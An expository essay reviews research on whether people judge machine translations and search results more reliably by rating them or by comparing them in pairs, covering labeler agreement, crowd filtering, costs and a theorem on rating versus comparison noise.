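In 2012, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues questioned in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* whether the switch had worked. Agreement on rankings had fallen from a kappa of 0.44 in 2010 to 0.38 in 2011 and 0.28 in 2012. They wrote that labelers were now less consistent than they had been with fluency and adequacy ratings in 2007. This was true of self-consistency, but agreement between labelers was lower only when compared with the rescored 2007 ratings, since the original fluency and adequacy ratings had kappas of 0.250 and 0.226.

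They also pointed out that the organizers had changed two things at once in 2007. Labelers now gave one judgment instead of two, and they ranked translations instead of scoring them on a fixed scale. Agreement rose overall, but one of the changes could have lowered it while the other raised it by more.

The figures for later years, averaged over languages, come from Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*:

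| Year | Kappa between labelers | Kappa for self-consistency | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.373 | 0.623 | Researchers, volunteers, students |
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 | Researchers and crowd workers |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 | Researchers and crowd workers |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 | Researchers |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.595 | Researchers |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.529 | Researchers |

Agreement was lowest in the years when the organizers included crowd workers, and it returned to about the 2007 level once they used only researchers again. The later figures would be somewhat higher under the 2007 formula, because they use a stricter estimate of chance agreement, based on how often labelers gave each answer. Agreement also depends on how similar the translations are. For Czech to English, kappa dropped from 0.458 to 0.244 in a single year, which Bojar and colleagues attributed partly to a group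 of systems of nearly equal quality. After nine years, agreement on rankings had barely passed the level at which Koehn said people should worry.

Ranking drew other complaints. A system could gain or lose unfairly through contrast with the other translations on the same screen. Researchers slightly favored the output of their own systems. The number of judgments needed to tell the systems apart also seemed to grow with the square of the number of systems, because the number of pairs does.

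### A slider and a filter

In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) proposed improving ratings rather than replacing them with rankings. They had crowd workers rate translations on a continuous scale. Filtering out unreliable workers raised self-consistency by up to 0.101 in kappa, and filtering combined with standardizing the scores raised agreement between workers by up to 0.144. Both gains are relative to unfiltered ratings, so they do not show that ratings are better than rankings.

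Graham, Baldwin and colleagues describe the full method, later called direct assessment, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* Labelers see one translation per screen and cannot go back to change earlier answers. For adequacy, they read a reference translation and move a slider to show how much they agree that the machine's version expresses the same meaning. The slider has 100 positions but no numbers. Labelers compare two texts in the same language, so they do not need to know the source language. However, their ratings depend on the reference, and a good translation with different wording may score too low. Labelers rate fluency separately, without a reference.

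Each batch of 100 translations includes 20 hidden tests: ten repeats of earlier items and ten damaged copies of other translations in the batch. For adequacy, software damages a copy by deleting some words (four from a translation of 9 to 15 words, for example). A careful labeler should score the damaged copy lower than the original and give similar scores to the repeats. The researchers applied a statistical test to each labeler's scores and discarded all ratings from anyone who did not reliably score the damaged copies lower. This compares labelers only with themselves, so strict and lenient labelers can both pass.

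Only 94 of the 319 people who rated Spanish-to-English translations for adequacy passed the filter. Those who did were also nearly always consistent on the repeated items.

To correct for calibration, the researchers standardized each worker's scores:

standardized score = (score − the worker's mean) / the worker's standard deviation

Suppose one worker averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. When standardized, an 80 from the first and a 50 from the second both become 1. Standardizing removes differences in strictness and in how much of the scale people use, but not the irregular kinds of miscalibration that Wang and Shah describe. It also assumes that everyone has rated material of about the same quality. A conference reviewer with a handful of papers may have a low average because the papers are bad, which may be why Langford's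 rescaling did harm. The assumption is safer in direct assessment, where every batch contains roughly equal numbers of translations from each system.

Because of that balance, strict and lenient workers affected all systems equally, so the raw averages put the systems in almost the same order as the standardized scores did.

### The rerun of the 2012 evaluation

Graham and colleagues tested the method by repeating part of the workshop's 2012 evaluation with the same translations. They counted how many pairs of systems each format could separate at the 5% significance level. With equal numbers of judgments, ratings separated 46 of the 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, and rankings separated only 13. For English to Spanish, ratings separated 36 of the 55 pairs and rankings 9. Both formats put the systems in broadly the same order.

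Much of this advantage comes from how many judgments can be used to compare two systems. The Spanish-to-English rankings supplied 475 pairwise judgments per system, but these were spread over 11 opponents, leaving fewer than 90 direct comparisons for an average pair of systems. The researchers tested each pair on those comparisons alone. With ratings, all 475 scores for a system count whenever it is compared with another. A model such as Bradley-Terry can recover some of the information lost with rankings by using the two systems' results against other opponents. Graham and colleagues knew of such models but chose to ask for ratings instead, since a ranking does not record how much better one translation is.

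The rerun also used different labelers. Its ratings came from crowd workers who had passed a strict filter, while the rankings had no such filter. Hidden damaged copies would work just as well for filtering in a ranking task, where a labeler who prefers the damaged version has made a mistake. The researchers also did not compare agreement directly, since kappa does not apply to a continuous scale.

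They reported 25.5 seconds for an adequacy rating and 12.3 for a fluency rating, against 50.9 seconds per translation for the 2012 rankings. The 50.9-second figure is hard to reconcile with the workshop's other timings for ranking. Labelers took 20 seconds per translation in 2007, and in 2016 they took 5 minutes and 12 seconds for three screens of five translations, or about 21 seconds each. By those figures, ranking was slightly faster than rating adequacy.

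### Why the workshop changed back

In 2016 the organizers still used ranking for the official results but also ran direct assessment for seven language pairs. They collected 341,520 adequacy ratings from crowd workers and kept 168,000 after filtering. The two formats produced nearly the same order of systems, with correlations between 0.920 and 0.997.

In *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) argued for using ratings alone the following year, citing the high correlations and two practical advantages. Crowd workers could do all the evaluation of translations into English, leaving researchers to judge only the languages with too few workers. Ratings would also take half the time or less. Ranking required about 8 hours of work per system, while 500 ratings would take 2.5 hours.

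Rating saved time because it needed fewer translations. Each translation took about as long to rate (18 seconds) as to rank (20 seconds). Ranking 1,500 translations took 8 hours. If half of the ratings fail the filter, collecting 500 usable ones takes about 5 hours, which is still less than the ranking time but no longer less than half of it.

The large statistical advantage that ratings had in the 2012 rerun did not reappear in the 2016 trial, where ratings separated almost as many pairs of systems as rankings did for the same number of translations. Graham called this comparison unfair because when several systems produced the same sentence, labelers ranked it once and the result counted for all of them, which increased the number of pairwise judgments by 75%. By then the organizers were also analyzing rankings with TrueSkill, a method similar to the Bradley-Terry model, so better use of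 the comparisons may explain part of the change.

Direct assessment became the official method in 2017. It was cheaper than ranking and gave almost the same results, which was a good reason to switch but does not show that people rate translations more accurately than they compare them.

### Which change to the ratings mattered

Direct assessment uses a slider instead of the five grades used in 2007, shows one translation at a time instead of five, collects fluency and adequacy ratings in separate sessions, and filters out careless workers. Graham's objection to the 2007 experiment also applies here, because so much changed at once that nobody can say which changes helped. Standardization was probably not the decisive change, since it made little difference in the rerun and Callison-Burch and colleagues had already normalized each labeler's scores in 2007 before averaging them for each system.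 They used the raw scores only to calculate agreement.

The bigger change may have been in what the researchers required of the ratings. Kappa measures agreement on single items, but evaluating systems requires accurate averages, and random errors largely cancel in an average. Standardized ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of 1,300 ratings has a standard error of only about 0.03, however seldom two labelers choose the same score. Low agreement on single ratings was therefore a poor reason to conclude that ratings could not rank systems. In 2007 the ratings and rankings had often picked the same winner. Fluency, adequacy, sentence ranking and phrase ranking all agreed on the best system in 5 of 14 contests, and at least three of them agreed in 10.

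Averaging scores across a system's translations does not make the score of any single translation more accurate. Graham and colleagues noted that accurate scores for single translations require many people to rate the same sentence. The workshop's experience therefore implies less about uses that depend on individual judgments, such as the feedback that researchers later used to train translation models. The organizers had the same problem when they checked automatic metrics on single sentences, and in 2017 they began converting direct assessment scores into preferences between pairs of translations for this purpose.

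The workshop, now a conference, has kept changing its rating format since. In 2024 it adopted Error Span Annotation, in which labelers mark each error in a translation as minor or major and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. Professional labelers used this format for most languages in 2025. For two language pairs, they instead classified errors by type and severity, and a formula converted the errors into a score. Unlike the 2007 scales, both formats require labelers to mark specific errors before the translation receives a score.

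## Relevance judgments from crowd workers

The six labelers in the Microsoft study were familiar with web search and had judged pages before. Workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower are cheaper, doing small tasks for a few cents each, but have little or no training. To test whether comparisons keep their advantage with such workers, Hui and Berberich used CrowdFlower to collect ratings, strict comparisons and weak comparisons of the same documents.

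The experiment used 12 queries from TREC's web search evaluations of 2013 and 2014. Each query had 12 documents, four from each of the three grades assigned by TREC's trained labelers (non-relevant, relevant and highly relevant). Workers in the rating format used the same three grades. Workers in the comparison formats judged all 66 pairs per query, and the weak version also let them call two documents equivalent. At least three workers answered each question and the majority decided, with votes weighted by accuracy when there was no clear winner. To stay on the job, workers had to get 70% of the test questions right. The correct answers came from TREC's own labels, so the filter favored people who agreed with TREC.

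| Format | Kappa between workers | Median time to decide | Median time including reading | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on three grades | 0.170 | 1.52 s | 19.55 s | $9.36 |
| Strict comparisons | 0.498 | 1.37 s | 25.28 s | $62.10 |
| Weak comparisons | 0.253 | 1.57 s | 24.57 s | $76.80 |

### The effect of a tie button

A kappa of 0.498 on a question with two equally common answers means that workers agreed about 75% of the time, as did the Microsoft experts. But the workers had an easier task, because their documents were spread evenly over three grades, while the experts compared pages that had all ranked in a search engine's top five.

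The gap between agreement on preferences (0.498) and agreement on ratings (0.170) exaggerates the advantage of preferences, because workers who rank documents the same way can still rate them differently if some are stricter than others. A fairer comparison would infer preferences from each worker's ratings and measure agreement on those, which Hui and Berberich did not do.

They found that adding a tie button halved kappa and left weak comparisons with no significant advantage over ratings. To see why, they recalculated kappa after merging answers. Counting ties as votes for one of the two documents left kappa about the same (0.247 or 0.266). Merging the two preferences, so that the only question was whether a worker had declared a tie, lowered kappa to 0.073. Workers hardly agreed on when two documents were close enough to call equal. The "definitely" buttons in the Microsoft study had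 the same calibration problem.

### Agreement with TREC's trained labelers

Hui and Berberich also inferred preferences from TREC's grades and measured how well the workers' majority answers agreed with them. Kappa was 0.282 for preferences inferred from the crowd's ratings, 0.419 for weak comparisons and 0.530 for strict ones. TREC had given both documents the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs, and a strict comparison cannot match a tie. To get the 0.530 figure, the researchers assumed that workers would have agreed with TREC on half of those pairs if TREC had been forced to choose. Without that assumption, kappa for strict comparisons is 0.358, lower than for weak ones.

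The 576 pairs that TREC graded differently allow a comparison without the assumption:

| Format | Matched TREC | Tied | Opposite of TREC | Matched after breaking ties by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 55% | 31% | 14% | 71% |
| Weak comparisons | 62% | 31% | 7% | 77% |
| Strict comparisons | 81% | n/a | 19% | 81% |

*Calculated from the published tables. The row for ratings is an estimate that assumes errors on the two documents are independent.*

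Strict comparisons, which don't allow ties, beat ratings by about ten percentage points, close to the gap in agreement among the Microsoft experts. Workers who could declare a tie matched TREC 90% of the time when they named a winner, so the tie option separates confident answers from doubtful ones. If workers without that option did equally well on the clearer pairs, they must have matched TREC on about 63% of the pairs that the others called ties. People can apparently see some differences that they would dismiss as too small if they could declare a tie.

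TREC's labels can also be wrong. Hui and Berberich found around 20 documents that the workers seemed to have judged more accurately than TREC. For example, TREC had graded a page on the history of the internet as highly relevant to the query "view my internet history".

They concluded that strict comparisons from a crowd agree with TREC about as well as trained labelers agree with one another, citing the Microsoft study's figure of 74.5%. But that figure measures agreement between pairs of individual labelers, while they compared TREC with the pooled vote of three screened workers. Pooling removes some noise, so the individual workers were probably less reliable than the trained labelers.

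### Time and money

The speed advantage did not hold, as the median strict comparison took 29% longer than a rating when reading time was included. Workers decided 0.15 seconds faster at the median when comparing, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It is also hard to interpret, because decision timing started only when workers clicked a button to reveal the options, and many had presumably made up their minds while reading.

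Reading took up most of the time because these documents took more than 20 seconds each, while the Microsoft experts rated a page in about six seconds in total. Average reading time was only 50% longer for two documents than for one, perhaps because workers skimmed once they had found a decisive difference, or because they had already seen one of the documents in another pair.

At the median times, one person takes about 4 minutes to rate 12 documents and 28 minutes to compare all 66 pairs. Sorting the documents would take about 30 comparisons, or 13 minutes. Hui and Berberich paid the same amount per document read, so the strict comparisons cost 6.6 times as much as the ratings. The same money would have bought about 20 ratings of each document instead of three. Averaging 20 ratings would have produced far fewer ties and less noise, and might have closed the ten-point gap. Nobody tested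 this, although anyone with a fixed budget would want to know the result.

### Transitivity with different people

The crowd's majority votes were transitive in 96% of triples for strict comparisons, and in at least 91% for every query, even though they came from changing groups of people. This made them nearly as consistent as individual Microsoft experts. Sorting is therefore a reasonable shortcut for crowds too, as long as several people vote on each pair.

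With ties allowed, the share of transitive triples fell to 75%, which was still well above chance. Random answers with the same rate of ties (39%) would have made only about 45% of triples transitive, compared with 75% for random answers without ties. Nearly all of the failures involved ties. Triples without a tie were transitive 98% of the time, and those with one tie 90%. When at least two of the three pairs were ties, the third was also a tie only 32% of the time.

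That kind of failure need not be an error. Suppose B is slightly better than A and C is slightly better than B, with each step too small to notice. A careful person would call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer C to A. Researchers who collect weak comparisons therefore cannot safely group tied documents and skip the remaining pairs, although some earlier work assumed they could.

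### Clicks and careless workers

Whether search engine users would agree with a judgment matters more than whether trained labelers would. Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues (2013), in *User intent and assessor disagreement in web search evaluation*, collected weak comparisons from crowd workers and trained judges and checked them against users' clicks. According to Hui and Berberich, making comparisons improved the crowd's judgments until they matched clicks nearly as well as the trained judges' did. Yet the crowd workers agreed with one another far less, with a kappa of 0.24 against 0.54 for the trained judges. Labelers can evidently disagree a good deal and still predict what users choose, possibly because users also want different things. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, mention the hypothesis that comparisons may match clicks better because seeing two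 results side by side gives labelers context.

Simple questions are easy to answer without thinking. Zhu and Carterette (2010), in *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 13 cents for 17 comparisons between layouts of a search results page, which differed in where the images appeared. They used comparisons because they thought a whole layout would be hard to rate on an absolute scale, but did not test this. Two of the 17 questions were traps that showed the same layout twice, so an attentive worker should have answered "no preference".

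Eight of the 33 workers failed the traps. Of the 25 who passed, 17 started slowly and then settled into a steady pace, as one would expect of someone learning a task. Two had a single long interruption. The other six alternated between fast and slow answers, which Zhu and Carterette took as a sign of wandering attention. Workers also rated the images on each page from 1 to 3, and four of those who had passed the traps gave suspicious ratings. Two gave nearly every page the same rating, and two cycled through the ratings in a regular pattern, perhaps to look random. Some workers thus seemed to take only one of the two tasks seriously.

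With 33 workers, these percentages are rough, and the study can't show whether people cheat more when comparing than when rating, but it is relevant to filter design. A trap with two identical items works only when ties are allowed, and a worker who always clicks "no preference" will pass it. Strict comparisons need a different trap, such as a good answer next to an irrelevant one, which a random clicker has an even chance of getting right. Clarke and colleagues later put three such traps in every batch of ten comparisons, and a random clicker would pass all three one time in eight.

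### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation is an alternative to pairwise comparison that also avoids fixed grades. The psychologist Stanley Stevens proposed it in the 1950s for measuring sensations such as loudness. Labelers give each document any positive number they like, so they can always give a higher number than before. If the second document seems half as relevant as the first, it should get half the first one's number. Labelers see one document at a time, so this is a form of rating, but they judge each document relative to the one before.

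Maddalena and Mizzaro (2015), in *Judging relevance using magnitude estimation*, reported a small pilot in which magnitude estimation ordered documents consistently with ordinary grades, and the order in which documents were shown had little or no effect. A 2015 paper led by Andrew Turpin reported a larger experiment. Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues extended it in *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, collecting more than 50,000 scores from 1,481 CrowdFlower workers for 4,269 documents on 18 topics.

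Workers practiced by assigning numbers to three lines of different lengths. They then answered a question about the search topic and scored eight documents in random order, spending at least 20 seconds on each. Every set included one document known to be highly relevant and one known to be irrelevant. Workers who gave the irrelevant document the higher number had to revise that score before finishing the task.

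Since one worker may score in single digits and another in hundreds, the researchers rescaled the scores using geometric means (for eight scores, the eighth root of their product):

normalized score = score × (geometric mean for the topic / geometric mean of the worker's set)

For a smaller set of four documents, one worker might give scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another might give 10, 20, 30 and 40. The geometric means are 2.2 for the first worker, 22.1 for the second and 7.0 for all eight scores. After rescaling, both workers' scores become 3.2, 6.3, 9.5 and 12.6. The correction preserves ratios, so it doesn't correct for a worker who stretches them, for instance by scoring the same documents 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. People also favor round numbers, and the scores 1, 2, 5 and 10 were especially common in the raw data.

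Each document received at least ten scores, and the researchers usually took the median. On average, the medians put documents in the same order as expert grades did. Common measures of search quality, such as NDCG, add up how much a searcher gains from each result and give more weight to results near the top. Researchers usually decide by convention how much more a highly relevant page is worth than a relevant one. When Maddalena and colleagues used the workers' scores to set these values instead, the ranking of the best search systems changed substantially, partly because workers differed in how much more valuable they found a better document.

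Comparisons don't supply those distances directly. A model such as Bradley-Terry has to infer them from how often people disagree, which is not the same as how much more useful one page is than another. The number of judgments needed for magnitude estimation also grows in proportion to the number of documents. At ten scores each, a hundred documents need 1,000 judgments, compared with 4,950 for a single pass over all the pairs. Magnitude estimation cost about 40 cents per document, whereas an earlier crowd project had paid around 10 cents per document for five ordinary grades. Agreement with expert grades shows that the method orders documents about as well as grades do, but the main weakness of this evidence is that it gives little indication of whether the method would beat comparisons.

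### Judging fewer pairs

Much of the work on comparisons after 2017 has tried to avoid judging most of the pairs. Clarke and colleagues argued that a complete ranking is unnecessary because searchers mainly see the first few results. They proposed using ordinary grades to discard weak documents and comparisons to order only the best five or so.

If labelers are reliable, a knockout tournament finds the top documents efficiently. Finding the best of 16 documents takes 15 comparisons, since each one eliminates a document. The second best can only have lost to the winner, so it must be one of the winner's four opponents. Sorting all 16 could take 45 comparisons or more. Clarke and colleagues considered 173 questions from a TREC evaluation of conversational search, for which labelers had already graded 29,350 passages. They estimated that finding the top five passages for each question would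 take at most 5,429 comparisons, adding 18.5% to the number of judgments.

A knockout tournament can easily eliminate the best document when labelers make mistakes. If the better document wins each comparison 75% of the time, the best of 16 has only a 32% chance of winning all four rounds. For crowd workers, Clarke and colleagues therefore paired each document with at least seven random opponents, dropped those that lost most of their comparisons, and repeated this until nine or fewer remained. Workers then compared all the remaining pairs. A hundred documents take roughly 350 comparisons in the first round, and the number halves with each round after that, for a total of about 670.

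On the TREC questions, the method used 15,349 comparisons, nearly three times the number estimated for reliable labelers, at about 25 cents each. The researchers ran the first stage of a knockout themselves to find a single best answer per question. Their choice matched the crowd's in 36% of cases and was among the crowd's top five in 82%. The crowd seemed to prefer shorter and more direct answers, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in taste.

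Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, looked for a better method in a branch of machine learning that studies this problem. A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, decides which option to try next based on the results so far. In a dueling bandit algorithm, each trial compares two options and gives only a noisy indication of which is better. The algorithm tries to find the best option overall in as few trials as possible.

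Yan and colleagues simulated 100 items in a strict order, with the better item winning 75% of the time, and allowed 1,000 comparisons. Three standard dueling bandit algorithms found the best item in 11% to 14% of runs. Clarke and colleagues' method found it in 50%, using 599 to 759 comparisons, although it often returned several items tied for first. Dueling bandits have mostly been used to choose between ranking algorithms online, where another trial is easy to get. One of the tested algorithms sometimes needed 93 judgments of the same pair, and with human labelers each judgment would have to come from a different person.

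The researchers then used the better method on 50 questions from another TREC evaluation, collecting 10,697 comparisons at just under 36 cents each. They ran the final round twice with new judgments, and the two runs shared a best answer for only 22 questions. But the collection also happened to contain exact duplicates, which should rank close together. For the ten questions where the top passage had duplicates and the pool was large enough to need pruning, 9 of the 12 duplicates also reached the top five. The method seems good at finding a small group of strong answers but unreliable at picking the single best one.

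### Why search evaluation kept its grades

Despite this research, evaluators have mostly kept using grades. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues wrote in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) that evaluation exercises had rarely adopted comparisons, and that commercial search services judge results individually against written guidelines. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) still used grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, when it repeated a classic study of disagreement between labelers.

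Arabzadeh and colleagues blame the number of judgments and the lack of accepted ways to score a search engine against a set of preferences. Large trials also did little to encourage a switch from grades. Arabzadeh and colleagues report that Sakai and Zeng collected comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of documents and found no clear advantage over grades, and that Yang and colleagues found comparisons to be as reliable as grades. Clarke and colleagues read Sakai and Zeng's work more favorably, because measures based on comparisons agreed better with people's choices between whole pages of results. But equal reliability is a weak reason to replace grades, which need fewer judgments and have decades of data behind them.

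Better agreement between labelers, the main argument for comparisons, also matters less than it seems for ranking search engines. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, the overlap between the new labels and the originals was only 0.15, but the two sets produced nearly the same ranking of search systems, with a correlation of 0.897. The 2000 study it repeated found an overlap of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.890. Labeling errors on single documents largely cancel out across many queries, as they do across many sentences in machine translation.

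The case for comparisons has become stronger where search engines have become good, because grades can't separate two systems that both return top-grade results. For one question about foods high in iron, TREC's labelers gave 55 passages the top grade. When Clarke and colleagues added the crowd's top five passages to the grades and scored systems by how closely they matched the resulting order, they could statistically separate 76.5% of pairs of systems. With grades alone, the same kind of score separated 71.0%, and the evaluation's official measure separated 71.7%.

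Arabzadeh and colleagues found a way to use preference judgments with far fewer comparisons. MS MARCO, a popular set of search questions, usually lists one known answer per question, and systems are scored by how high they rank it. For 5,112 questions, a modern system ranked a different passage first. Crowd workers compared that passage with the official answer and preferred the system's choice in 59% of cases, so a system that always returned the official answer would have had a perfect leaderboard score while giving people results they liked less. The researchers proposed keeping the best known answer for each question and comparing it with any new passage that a system ranks first. Each new passage then needs one comparison instead of one for every document in the pool.

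## Seven Mechanical Turk tasks and the theory of when comparing is better

Search and translation researchers mostly measured agreement, because there is no answer key for the relevance of a page or the quality of a translation. Nihar Shah's group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave crowd workers questions that mostly had known numerical answers, so it could count mistakes directly. The group reported the experiments in 2014, along with a theory of when a comparison is more useful than a score. It revised several figures for the 2016 journal version, and the revisions weaken the case for comparisons.

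### The experiments

Five of the seven tasks had correct answers. Workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the frequencies of piano notes, and the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, workers gave opinions on how relevant an image was to the query "Internet" and how good an advertising tagline was for a product.

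For each task, the researchers recruited 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each one to a rating or comparison version, with about 50 in each. In the rating version, workers typed a number for every item. In the comparison version, they saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher number. Everyone received 20 cents, and nobody could do the same task twice.

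To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into inferred preferences. They took the numbers a worker had given to consecutive items and checked whether the correct item had the higher number, counting a tie as half an error. Since both numbers came from the same worker, it did not matter whether that worker tended to estimate high or low. For the two opinion tasks, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

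| Task | Items | Error, 2014 | Error, 2016 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 25 | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages | 10 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 16 | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
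| Misspelled words | 8 | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
| Image relevance | 20 | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |

*Comparisons first, ratings second. Times are for the whole task. Item counts come from the 2014 version.*

In the 2014 table, comparisons did better than ratings in every row. Workers who typed in distances between cities put them in the wrong order 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In the 2016 version by Shah and colleagues, that figure is 20%, which removes most of the advantage of comparing. Two of the times also appear to have been swapped. The time for comparing paragraphs went from 144 seconds to 316, and the time for rating distances went from 305 seconds to 144. The 2016 journal article doesn't comment on these changes. A 2015 conference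 paper by Shah and colleagues still described the error in the distance ratings as significantly higher.

With the revised figures, comparisons had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, but several of the gaps are small. If there were 50 workers per format and one fewer pair than items, only the gaps for circles and piano notes are larger than chance would easily produce. They are about ten and three standard errors, respectively, while the gaps for ages, distances and misspellings are less than two. This rough calculation treats all answers as independent, which probably makes the gaps look more reliable than they are.

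Circle areas and piano notes are also the two tasks in which people judge a single physical quantity by eye or ear. The tagline task is the closest of the seven to judging the quality of writing, and ratings did slightly better on it. Both formats did poorly, though, with workers disagreeing on 42% to 44% of the answers, compared with 50% if they had answered at random.

### How many answers the times cover

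The comparison version of every task took less time than the rating version, but the times are for whole tasks, and Shah and colleagues did not report how many pairs workers saw. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers gave half as many answers in the comparison version. That version took 54% as long as the rating version for circles, 57% for images and 73% for taglines, so a single comparison would have taken longer than a single rating.

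For three tasks the number of pairs has a lower limit. The researchers later computed scores for the misspelled paragraphs, the distances and the notes, which is possible only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Linking n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons. If all workers saw the same pairs, the times per answer come out as follows:

| Task | Fewest possible comparisons | Longest possible time per comparison | Time per rating |
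|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 7 | 45 s | 66 s |
| City distances | 15 | 5.6 s | 9.0 s |
| Piano notes | 9 | 7.3 s | 13.4 s |

*Calculated from the 2016 times.*

On these tasks, a comparison took at most about two thirds as long as a rating. The gap may have been smaller for the age task. Shah and colleagues could not compute scores for the ages because the pairs did not link all the photographs together, as would happen if they had split the ten photographs into five separate pairs. If they did, a comparison took 6.2 seconds and a rating 7.0.

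### Why sorted ratings can lose to direct comparisons

One objection to asking for comparisons is that researchers could sort ratings instead. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this objection precise. Processing data cannot add information about what the data describe, so if someone sorts ratings and discards the numbers, no estimate based on the order alone can beat the best estimate based on the ratings.

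The theorem is right, but it only covers an order computed from those ratings. A worker who compares two circles side by side is making a new measurement, with its own errors. Suppose one circle fills 40% of its box and the other 50%, and a worker's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points around the truth. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 14 points, because both errors contribute to it. The smaller circle then gets the higher estimate 24% of the time. If the same worker can judge the difference directly, with a standard deviation of 7 points, the mistake happens only 8% of the time.

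This tests whether people compare two items by silently rating both. If they did, the noise in a comparison would be √2 times the noise in a rating, and the two versions of each task would have the same error rate. Lower error on direct comparisons means that comparison noise is less than √2 times rating noise. In a 2015 preprint, Shah and colleagues went further and assumed that comparisons have less noise than single ratings. That doesn't follow from the error rates, and the journal version makes the weaker claim, with the √2.

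Shah and colleagues cite psychological research to explain why the two kinds of judgment would differ. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, review experiments in which people learn to name items that vary in one respect, such as tones of different pitch. People are bad at this, even when they can easily tell any two of the tones apart. Their answers carry about 2.3 bits of information for pitch, equivalent to identifying five tones without error, and about 2.7 bits for the area of a circle. Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps. For example, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz in one experiment had almost no effect on accuracy.

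Stewart and colleagues proposed that people have no lasting internal scale for such quantities. In their account, people judge how far the current item differs from the previous one, then combine that difference with what they were told about the previous item to reach an answer. A rating would then be a comparison too, with an item that is no longer present. This would explain why answers throughout these experiments drift toward the previous item.

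Other psychologists dispute the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that it predicts people's choices but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which they thought the model could not explain without making its other predictions worse. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this effect but underestimates its size. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people directly how much a line's length had changed from the previous one. People did poorly, and their errors did not follow the pattern seen when people name lengths. Guest and colleagues concluded that people more likely compare each item with remembered examples.

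The case against the data processing objection doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it relies only on an observation both sides accept, that people can tell two items apart much better than they can put a number on either. But that observation comes from judgments of simple quantities such as pitch and area, where the Mechanical Turk comparisons also did best. It gives much less reason to expect that people are better at comparing taglines than at rating them.

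### The theorem

Less noise in each answer may not make comparisons better than ratings, because a comparison yields only one bit while a rating yields a number. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of the items' true scores when many answers are pooled.

In their model, a rating is the true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σc. A comparison follows Thurstone's model: the worker perceives the difference between two scores plus noise with standard deviation σ, and reports only which item seems better. There are d items and n answers in total, spread evenly over the items or the pairs. All true scores lie between −B and B and add up to zero. The theorem concerns the best possible method of estimation in the worst case, meaning for whichever true scores make its error largest. The average squared error per item is then

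ratings: σc² · d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · σ² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ² · d/n

The result for ratings is easy to check. Each item receives n/d ratings, and averaging them divides the variance σc² by n/d. For comparisons, κ depends on the easiest pair the model allows, an item with score B against one with score −B. It is the chance of a right answer on that pair multiplied by the chance of a wrong one, so it is at most 0.25. (The journal version states the d/n rate for the sum over all items, which should be d times as large.)

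Both errors are proportional to d/n, the number of items divided by the number of answers, so which format is better depends on the ratio of the two kinds of noise and on the constants, not on d or n. This partly answers the complaint that large collections need too many comparisons. To keep the error per item constant, the number of comparisons only has to grow in proportion to the number of items, as with ratings.

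### A worked case

The constants are a serious weakness. With B = 1 and comparison noise σ = 10, the better item wins only 58% of the time even on the easiest possible pair, so κ is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244. The upper bound for comparisons is 5/0.244² × 100 × d/n, about 8,400 × d/n. Comparisons are certain to be better only if σc² exceeds 8,400, so rating noise must be above 92, about nine times the comparison noise.

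In the other direction, the lower bound guarantees an advantage for ratings only if their noise is below 0.14, about one seventieth of the comparison noise. If the rating noise is between 0.14 and 92, the theorem doesn't settle which format is better. Changing σ does not help much, since the required ratio never falls below 8.9, because κ cannot exceed 0.25, and rises to about 100 with σ = 1.

The ratios of rating noise to comparison noise in the experiments were far below nine. If the true gaps between items are roughly normally distributed, the 2016 error rates imply ratios of about 2.2 for circles, 1.25 for notes, and 0.9 to 1.0 for ages, distances and misspellings. Only the 46% error for distances in the 2014 table, which the authors later replaced, would imply a ratio of about nine.

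The 2016 version covers a broader family of models but does not provide a tighter threshold. It does not specify the numerical constants, and Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary for future work.

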